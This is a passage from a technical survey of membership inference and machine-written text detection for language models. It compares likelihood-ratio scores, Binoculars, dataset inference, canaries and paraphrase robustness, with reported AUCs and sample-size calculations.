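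After one pass over the training data, detecting membership and detecting machine-written text no longer have the same ideal denominator. For membership, the better comparison is with D(x), the loss the same model would have without the text, which LiRA estimates by training models that leave the text out. For machine-written text, the signal is how well the model predicts the text relative to how likely a human would be to write it, which is much higher for the model's own writing than for a typical human text.

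### Three substitutes for the unknown denominator

Every practical score needs a substitute for P_H(x), and the baselines differ in what they use and in how they compare it with P_M(x).

| Score | Substitute for P_H(x) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | The text's probability under another model | Difference of log-probabilities |
| Neighbours | The typical probability of altered copies under the target | Difference of log-probabilities |
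| zlib ratio | The probability implied by the compressed size | Quotient of log-probabilities |

A difference of log-probabilities is the logarithm of a ratio, so the reference-model score has exactly the form the theorem requires, apart from averaging over tokens. The neighbour score has the same form, but its denominator comes from the target model rather than an outside source. Using it to estimate the likelihood ratio therefore depends on Mattern and colleagues' assumption that the neighbours are about as likely as the original. The total gap of 6 nats for the invented court report corresponds to a Λ of about 400.

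The zlib ratio divides one log-probability by another, which can reverse the ranking given by the likelihood ratio. Suppose text A has a total loss of 100 nats under the target and 110 under the substitute, while text B has 1,000 and 1,020. The likelihood ratio is e¹⁰, about 22,000, for A and e²⁰, about 485 million, for B, so B looks more like a member. The quotient is 0.91 for A and 0.98 for B, and a lower quotient suggests membership, so A looks more like a member. The same difference in loss changes the quotient more when the text is short or easy to predict.

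Applying the theorem literally would not work with zlib, however, because zlib is such a weak model of text. The 220-token news item would get a likelihood ratio of 2³⁸⁵⁰ whether or not it was a member. The quotient is a usable score, but it is only loosely related to Λ. One version of Koike and colleagues' paper states the theorem as a quotient of log-probabilities, but the Neyman–Pearson lemma supports only the ratio of the probabilities.

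### Twelve methods on two tasks

Koike and colleagues predicted that a score that approximates Λ well should do well on both tasks. They tested seven membership attacks, five detectors of machine-written text, and simple baselines such as plain loss. For membership, they used five Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and five domains of the MIMIR benchmark, leaving out GitHub and the mathematical problems. For detection, they used RAID, a benchmark of human and machine-written texts in eight domains, with output from GPT-2 XL, MPT-30B-Chat and Llama 2 70B Chat. For both tasks, they computed the scores with access to the relevant model's probabilities.

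The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.66, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among the ten best membership methods, the correlation was 0.78. With only 15 distinct methods, the true value behind the 0.66 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Several methods are also variants of one another and would tend to rank near each other on any task.

The next table gives the average AUCs for plain loss and the three corrections.

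| Score | Membership | Machine-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.534 | 0.973 |
| zlib ratio | 0.535 | 0.812 |
| Neighbours | 0.539 | 0.819 |
| Reference model | 0.537 | 0.631 |

For detecting membership, the averages for plain loss and the three corrections are within 0.005 of each other. With about 1,000 texts per group in each domain, the standard error of each average is about 0.006, so their order means little. Detecting machine-written text was far easier, but all three corrections did much worse than plain loss on that task. This counts against the corrections being good estimates of Λ, since a good estimate of the denominator should have helped.

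The reference model was a smaller relative of the model that wrote the text, such as the smallest GPT-2 for GPT-2 XL. It probably also has a low loss on the machine-written text, so subtracting that loss removes most of the signal. On recipes by Llama 2, the AUC fell to 0.126, meaning the score ranked the human recipe as more machine-like in about 87% of human-machine pairs.

The neighbour score is the same as DetectGPT in this experiment, with identical settings and results. T5 rewrote about 30% of each text, far more than the single word that Mattern and colleagues changed. The AUCs are therefore weak evidence of how well one-word neighbours would have done on either task.

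### Why the zlib ratio transfers poorly

The zlib ratio ranked 10th of 15 on membership and 14th on detection. Koike and colleagues traced the drop to the ratio's denominator, the compressed size, by comparing the compressed sizes of 3,000 random texts from each benchmark. Members and non-members had nearly the same distribution of sizes, as expected if both are human writing from the same sources, but machine-written texts compressed better than human ones.

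Loss and compressed size therefore fall together, and the ratio barely changes. If a human-written news item has a loss of 3.0 and compresses to 600 bytes, and a machine-written one has a loss of 2.4 and compresses to 480 bytes, both have a ratio of 0.005, although loss alone would have separated them.

The zlib ratio's performance also varied widely between generators. Its average AUC was 0.977 on text by Llama 2, but only 0.731 on GPT-2 XL and 0.728 on MPT. In a second experiment, the researchers could not obtain probabilities from ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they scored those models' output with two smaller open models. With these two models, the zlib ratio scored 0.980 and 0.986 on GPT-4's encyclopedia articles, but 0.124 and 0.148 on GPT-4's scientific abstracts. The ratio's bias towards long texts could explain both results if GPT-4 wrote longer articles and shorter abstracts than the human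 authors did.

### Binoculars

Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text, had the best average on both tasks. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, designed it to solve a problem much like that of text difficulty. If GPT-4 is asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, its output is hard to predict without seeing the request, so a loss threshold misclassifies it as human writing.

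Binoculars divides the loss by the loss one would expect from a machine writing in the same context:

B(x) = L₁(x) / X₁₂(x), with X₁₂(x) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) · log p₂(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

L₁ is the text's loss under the first model. The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and gives the average loss under the second model if the first model had chosen the next token. Suppose after "New" the first model gives "York" 90% and "Delhi" 10%, while the second gives them 80% and 20%. The expected loss is 0.36 nats. If the text continues with "York", the first model's actual loss is 0.11 and the ratio at this position is 0.3. If it continues with "Delhi", the loss is 2.30 and the ratio is 6.4.

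A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text, and human texts average about 1. Hans and colleagues used two versions of Falcon-7B, an open model, and set the cut-off at 0.901. The capybara passage had a high loss of 2.20 but a score of 0.73. On three collections of news, stories and student essays, the method detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at an FPR of 0.01%. It is still a standard baseline, and *SPADE* (2026) runs it with newer pairs of models from the Llama and Qwen families.

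Binoculars is much less impressive at detecting membership. On the largest Pythia model, it had an AUC of 0.606 on Wikipedia, 0.550 on general web pages and 0.559 on biomedical papers. Fast-DetectGPT did better in all three domains, with AUCs of 0.629, 0.561 and 0.564. On the smallest model, Binoculars had AUCs between 0.504 and 0.517 across these domains.

The comparison with the reference-model score was also uneven. For Binoculars, Koike and colleagues paired each target with a Pythia model of the same size, trained on the deduplicated Pile. For the reference-model score, they always used a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, and the result on Wikipedia with the largest target was 0.585. Duan and colleagues had reached 0.639 on Wikipedia with the same target and StableLM as the reference, above Binoculars' 0.606. The two test sets may differ, but the reference-model score might well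 have ranked first with a better reference model.

### Members that look machine-written, and the reverse

Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on eleven famous human texts that language models have probably memorised. The US Constitution scored 0.76, well inside the machine range, and Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech and a passage from the series *Cosmos* also fell below the cut-off. Binoculars classified the other eight as human, including Bob Dylan's "Blowin' in the Wind", which scored 0.92 although its loss was only 1.12. Memorisation makes the model more confident about what comes next, which lowers the expected loss as well as the actual loss, so memorised text does not always get a low ratio.

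The opposite mistake is more serious for membership inference. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, attacked the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo, using members and non-members from MIMIR. They then replaced the non-members with machine-written texts, which they made by giving a language model the first 30 tokens of each human non-member and letting it continue to at most 200 tokens. The table gives the AUCs on Wikipedia.

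| Who wrote the non-members | Loss | Reference model | zlib ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.657 | 0.606 | 0.623 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B, the target | 0.238 | 0.061 | 0.687 |
| Pythia | 0.309 | 0.409 | 0.799 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.431 | 0.559 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.198 | 0.593 | 0.746 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.387 | 0.613 | 0.650 |

When the non-members were texts generated by the target model, GPT-Neo, the reference-model score had an AUC of 0.061. In 94% of random pairs, it rated the generated text as more likely to be training data than the actual training text. Plain loss gave the same wrong ordering with all five generators. A model generates text by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its output has a low loss.

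The reference-model score recovered when Llama or GPT-3.5 wrote the texts. The reference model probably predicts these texts well too, so the subtraction works as intended. When GPT-Neo wrote them, they were especially predictable for GPT-Neo, and the subtraction made them stand out more. A reference model that differed from the target only in not having trained on the text would predict the target's writing almost as well, and should largely avoid the problem.

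Naseh and Mireshghallah describe the zlib ratio as more robust because its AUC stayed above 0.5, but they don't explain why it did. Koike and colleagues' measurements suggest that the reason is how well machine-written text compresses, which raises its ratio and makes it look like a non-member. The machine-written texts in this test were non-members, so this would raise the AUC. The members were the same in every row, so the rise from 0.623 to 0.958 cannot mean that the ratio got better at recognising them. Some continuations may also have been shorter than the members, which would raise their ratios further.

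A high membership score therefore has at least two explanations. The model may have trained on the text, or a language model may have written it. Machine authorship can lower the loss more than a single training pass does. A publisher whose articles get an unusually low loss would need to know whether its writers had drafted them with that model or a similar one. Machine-written non-members are also a poor substitute for human-written ones in a benchmark. A dated copy can settle part of the question, because the target model cannot have written a text that existed before it did.

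## Testing a whole collection instead of one text

Many people who want a membership test have thousands of texts to check, such as a newspaper's articles or a benchmark's questions. Instead of judging each text, they can test whether a model's developers trained it on the collection as a whole. Dataset inference does this by comparing the collection with texts that were certainly not in the training data. If the collection scores as more likely to be training data on average, and the two groups are otherwise alike, the developers probably trained the model on it.

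### How many texts a test needs

An AUC of 0.52 is almost useless for judging one text. Under the normal-distribution formula used throughout, it corresponds to a gap between members and non-members of

d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(0.52) ≈ 0.07

standard deviations. Averaging over n texts doesn't change the gap, but it divides the random variation in each group's average by √n. A one-sided test that wrongly accuses 5% of the time and detects real training 80% of the time therefore needs

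n = 2 · (1.645 + 0.842)² / d²

texts in each group, where 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal quantiles for 95% and 80%.

| AUC on single texts | Gap in standard deviations | Texts needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.035 | 9,800 |
| 0.52 | 0.071 | 2,500 |
| 0.53 | 0.106 | 1,100 |
| 0.55 | 0.178 | 390 |
| 0.60 | 0.358 | 96 |

Doubling the gap cuts the number of texts needed to a quarter, so repetition in the training data makes the test much easier. Banaei and colleagues found that works repeated four to eight times become testable. They also re-ran OLMo 2's post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and 89% of the training effect remained afterwards.

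The formula assumes the texts are independent, but passages from the same book are not. Suppose 2,500 passages come from 50 books, 50 from each, and scores within a book have a correlation of 0.1. The passages then carry as much information as about 420 independent ones.

### Combining 52 scores

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, introduced the method for language models. They imagine a dispute in which an author supplies published work as the suspect set and unpublished work of the same kind as the held-out set. An arbiter with access to the model's loss then runs the test:

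1. Split both sets into two parts, A and B.
2. Compute 52 scores for every text. They include loss, the zlib ratio, Min-K%, comparisons with four reference models, and comparisons with copies altered by synonyms, typos, deletions or changes of case.
3. On part A, fit a linear regression that predicts from the scores whether a text is from the suspect set or the held-out set. This gives useful scores more weight.
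4. On part B, combine the scores with those weights and use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more member-like on average.

Choosing the weights on different texts from those in the final test matters because, with 52 scores, some combination would separate almost any two samples by chance. The weights also differed by type of text. Scores based on altered copies were important for general web pages, while perplexity was more useful on OpenWebText2, another web collection.

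Maini and colleagues tested Pythia models on 20 parts of the Pile, using its training texts as the suspect set and its validation texts as the held-out set. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the p-value was below their cut-off of 0.1 on all 20 parts, and often below 10⁻³⁰. About 100 texts were enough to get below the cut-off on more than half of the parts, and 1,000 were enough on all of them.

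These p-values are surprisingly small. With 1,000 texts in each group, a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ requires a combined score with an AUC above 0.6 on single texts. In Duan and colleagues' main tests, no individual score reached that level except on GitHub. Combining many scores may explain some of the gap, but small differences between the training and validation texts could too.

To check for false positives, the researchers split each validation set into two halves and compared the halves with each other. Every p-value was above 0.5, which shows that the procedure rarely raises a false alarm when both groups come from the same source. The check could not have found a difference in difficulty between the training and validation texts, because it used only validation texts.

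The check was also lenient because the researchers repeated each test with ten random splits and combined the p-values as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀). Ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, so the method leads to an accusation only if the individual p-values average about 0.01 or less. This makes false accusations less likely, but it also makes a combined p-value above 0.5 easy to get, since ten p-values of 0.07 would produce one.

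### From sentences to collections

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, measured how detection improves with the amount of text. They combined ten scores, including perplexity and the zlib ratio, with weights learned from 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members. A "paragraph" was a passage of up to 2,048 tokens. The table gives AUCs for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. For collections, it also gives the standard deviation over five runs.

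| Amount of text | ArXiv | HackerNews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence (43 tokens on average) | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| Paragraph | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.523 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.513 | 0.560 |
| Collection of 500 documents | 0.943 ± 0.025 | 0.709 ± 0.340 | 0.844 ± 0.132 |

Averaging scores across texts explains most of the improvement for collections. If an attack has an AUC of A on single texts, averaging its scores over K independent texts gives an AUC of Φ(√K · Φ⁻¹(A)). If each document counts as one paragraph, this formula predicts 0.94 for arXiv, 0.73 for HackerNews and 0.90 for Wikipedia, close to the measured values.

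The method did not work on every kind of text. Collections of 500 documents had AUCs of only 0.551 on court opinions, 0.550 on general web pages and 0.497 on GitHub. Puerto and colleagues conclude that adding up scores works only if the AUC for a single paragraph is above 0.51. A smaller advantage over chance could also be enough in principle, but a tester would need many thousands of documents.

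The results for collections are also less certain than they look. The Pile has only about 4,800 arXiv non-members, so the researchers created 1,000 overlapping collections by repeatedly drawing from the same documents. If they drew from about 4,000 members and 4,000 non-members, a chance difference of one standard error between the two pools would give an AUC of about 0.64 even if training had no effect. Drawing more collections from the same pools cannot average out that difference, which may be why the HackerNews result varied so much between runs.

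Fine-tuning data was much easier to detect. For a model fine-tuned to answer questions with step-by-step reasoning, the AUC was 0.793 for single questions and 0.993 for sets of 20.

### Small distribution shifts also add up

Averaging over many texts also makes any other difference between the groups easier to detect. Suppose the model never trained on the suspect texts, but they are slightly easier to predict than the held-out ones, by an amount that would give an AUC of 0.51. With 2,500 texts in each group, a test designed to have a 5% false-positive rate would have a 35% rate instead. With 10,000 texts in each group, the rate would rise to about 80%.

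Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, showed how easily dataset inference can produce a false positive. They collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a Pythia model on 450 of them. They then compared two groups of the remaining posts, neither of which the model had trained on. With five passages from each post, a blind classifier could barely distinguish the groups (AUC 0.52), but dataset inference falsely indicated that the model had trained on one of them (p = 0.002).

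Zhao and colleagues attribute the error to differences in topic between posts. Because they had assigned the posts at random, the error probably also arose because the test treats passages from the same post as independent, even though five passages about the same holiday are not five separate pieces of evidence. When they took 25 passages from each post, the blind classifier's AUC rose to 0.586. Averaging the scores within each post and then comparing posts should reduce the problem, but it leaves far fewer data points.

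Using a benchmark's official test split as the held-out set, instead of a random split, can produce false positives. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran dataset inference on four parts of the Pile and got the right answer in 28 of 32 cases. All four errors were failures to detect training on general web pages. They then tested OLMo 2 on the benchmarks MMLU and DROP, with the test questions as the held-out set. According to its documentation, OLMo 2 had not trained on either benchmark's training questions, but the method gave a positive result for all three sizes of the model on both. The training and test questions probably differ in difficulty or style.

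### Creating the missing held-out texts

Few authors have unpublished texts that match their published ones, so Zhao and colleagues tried to generate such texts. They fine-tuned a language model on part of an author's work, gave it the openings of other passages and had it write the endings. They used the real endings as the suspect set and the generated ones as the held-out set.

Generated text has its own style, so the method trains two classifiers to distinguish real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the target model's membership scores. If the scores improve the classification, that counts as evidence that the model was trained on the collection. With a p-value cut-off of 0.05, this gave the right answer on all 16 parts of the Pile tested. But four of the 16 non-member sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so Maini and colleagues' cut-off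 of 0.1 would have wrongly flagged them as training data.

The method also needs a lot of text to train a good generator. When Zarzecki and colleagues used only 2,000 documents from each part of the Pile, the text-only classifier easily recognised the generated endings, and the test was right in 12 of 32 cases. The test was right in 23 cases when the endings came from a generator trained on nearly all the available text.

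Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, found a way to get held-out data from exactly the same distribution. Many web pages and code files contain random strings in a known format, such as cryptographic hashes, shortened links and cryptocurrency addresses. A tester can generate new strings in the same format and compare the model's scores on them with its scores on the originals. This works because a model that hasn't trained on the originals should find them no easier to predict than the new strings. Rossi and colleagues report accurate results without false positives on Pythia and OLMo. However, novels and news articles rarely contain such strings, and a hash may appear on other websites, in which case a low loss would show that the model had trained on the hash but not necessarily on the suspect collection.

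### Can a membership score prove training?

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that membership scores are not convincing evidence against a commercial model, however good the scores become. To accuse a developer, a tester has to show that the same result would be unlikely if the developer had left the text out. Measuring this probability, the false-positive rate, directly would mean retraining the model many times without the text, which outsiders cannot do.

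The false-positive rate measured on other non-members can differ from the rate for the text in question. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a text that, when left out of training, has a loss of 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the rest. All other non-members always have a loss of 1. A cut-off at 0.5 never flags those other texts, so its false-positive rate appears to be zero, but it is 50% for the text in question.

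They also reject Maini and colleagues' suggestion that authors use unpublished drafts as held-out texts. A final version is usually more polished than a draft, so a model may find it easier to predict. More importantly, once a text is published, other web pages start to discuss it. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen at random between the names "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne" for her hero. A model trained on none of the books would still predict "Harry Potter" better, because it had trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about him. Combining results from more passages would not help, because the same bias affects all of them.

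Texts from just before and just after a model's training cut-off would be more alike, but comparing them would support claims only about the newest texts. The developer may also have collected a particular source long before the cut-off, in which case none of the suspect texts would be in the training data.

Puerto and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues and suggest that their own results on fine-tuned models could be strong evidence in court. Those results show that the signal can be large. But the researchers knew which texts were in the training data, so the experiments do not establish the false-positive rate for a different model and a different author's work.

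### Random canaries

Zhang and colleagues' preferred solution is to make the held-out texts equivalent by design. Before publishing an article, the author picks a random string, called a canary, and hides it in the page. Later, the author ranks the string by the model's loss among all the strings that could have been picked. If the set of possible strings is X and the author claims training only when the real one is among the k lowest, then

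false-positive rate ≤ k / |X|.

For any given model, at most k strings can be among the k lowest. If the model did not train on the canary and nothing else in its data depended on which string was chosen, the real string is a random member of the set. With 1,000 possible strings and k = 10, the false positive rate is therefore at most 1%, whatever the model or its training data. The string has to be meaningless so that nobody quotes or discusses it.

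A publisher can also combine evidence from many canaries. If it gives each of 5,000 articles its own canary and compares each canary with one unused alternative, the canary should have the lower loss in about 50% of cases when the model has not trained on the articles. A rate of 52% would be 2.8 standard errors above that.

Canaries cannot help with texts already published without them. Rossi and colleagues also point out that developers can filter out strings unrelated to the surrounding text. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, therefore insert plausible passages about an invented entity and its attributes. A tester can then ask the model about these attributes, which works even when the developer doesn't provide token probabilities.

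Zhang and colleagues also accept a model's long word-for-word copy of a text as evidence that it trained on the text, since a model is very unlikely to produce such a copy by chance. However, most texts that a model trained on only once cannot be extracted this way.

### A judge, a prosecutor and an accused developer

A developer may also try to hide the evidence. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, model a copyright dispute with three parties. The prosecutor presents a text and a membership score, and the accused developer may have paraphrased the text before training. The judge cannot inspect the training data and must decide using a fixed cut-off. Ertan and colleagues argue that a score is reliable evidence only if rewording the text without changing its meaning hardly affects the result.

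The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B for three epochs on texts from five domains of the MIMIR benchmark, using either the originals or paraphrases by other language models. One version of the paraphrases kept names, numbers and dates, and another removed them. They always tested the original texts. A blind classifier had AUCs between 0.498 and 0.528, so there was little distribution shift. The table gives averages over the five domains for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights.

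| Score | AUC: originals | AUC: paraphrases | AUC: paraphrases without facts | TPR at 1% FPR: originals | TPR at 1% FPR: paraphrases | TPR at 1% FPR: paraphrases without facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.669 | 0.574 | 0.533 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| zlib ratio | 0.676 | 0.578 | 0.536 | 3.9% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Reference model | 0.882 | 0.705 | 0.596 | 17.2% | 5.8% | 2.4% |

Paraphrasing weakened all three scores. The reference model still gave the best results, but its true-positive rate fell by two-thirds even when the paraphrases kept the facts. Paraphrasing weakened the signal less when the researchers fine-tuned all the model's weights, and AUCs were then 0.7 to 0.8. They did not test neighbour comparison.

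The lower scores are not necessarily a failure. If the developer trained only on a paraphrase, the original text was not in the training set, and a strict membership test should not flag it. Ertan and colleagues reply that copyright covers more than exact copies, so a useful test would have to detect reworded ones.

They also report that models trained on paraphrases kept the useful content of the originals, but the evidence is weak. When other language models graded answers to questions about the texts, the average score was 47.8 before fine-tuning, 49.5 after training on the originals and 52.8 after training on the paraphrases with facts. Training on the originals raised the score by less than two points, so the questions were a poor measure of what a model had learned from the texts.

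Ertan and colleagues set dataset inference aside as a separate question, but their figures suggest that paraphrasing would not hide a large collection. By the sample-size formula, an AUC of 0.574 requires about 180 texts in each group, and an AUC of 0.533 about 900. A newspaper could easily supply that many articles, but it would also need an equally large set of matching articles that the developer had never had access to.
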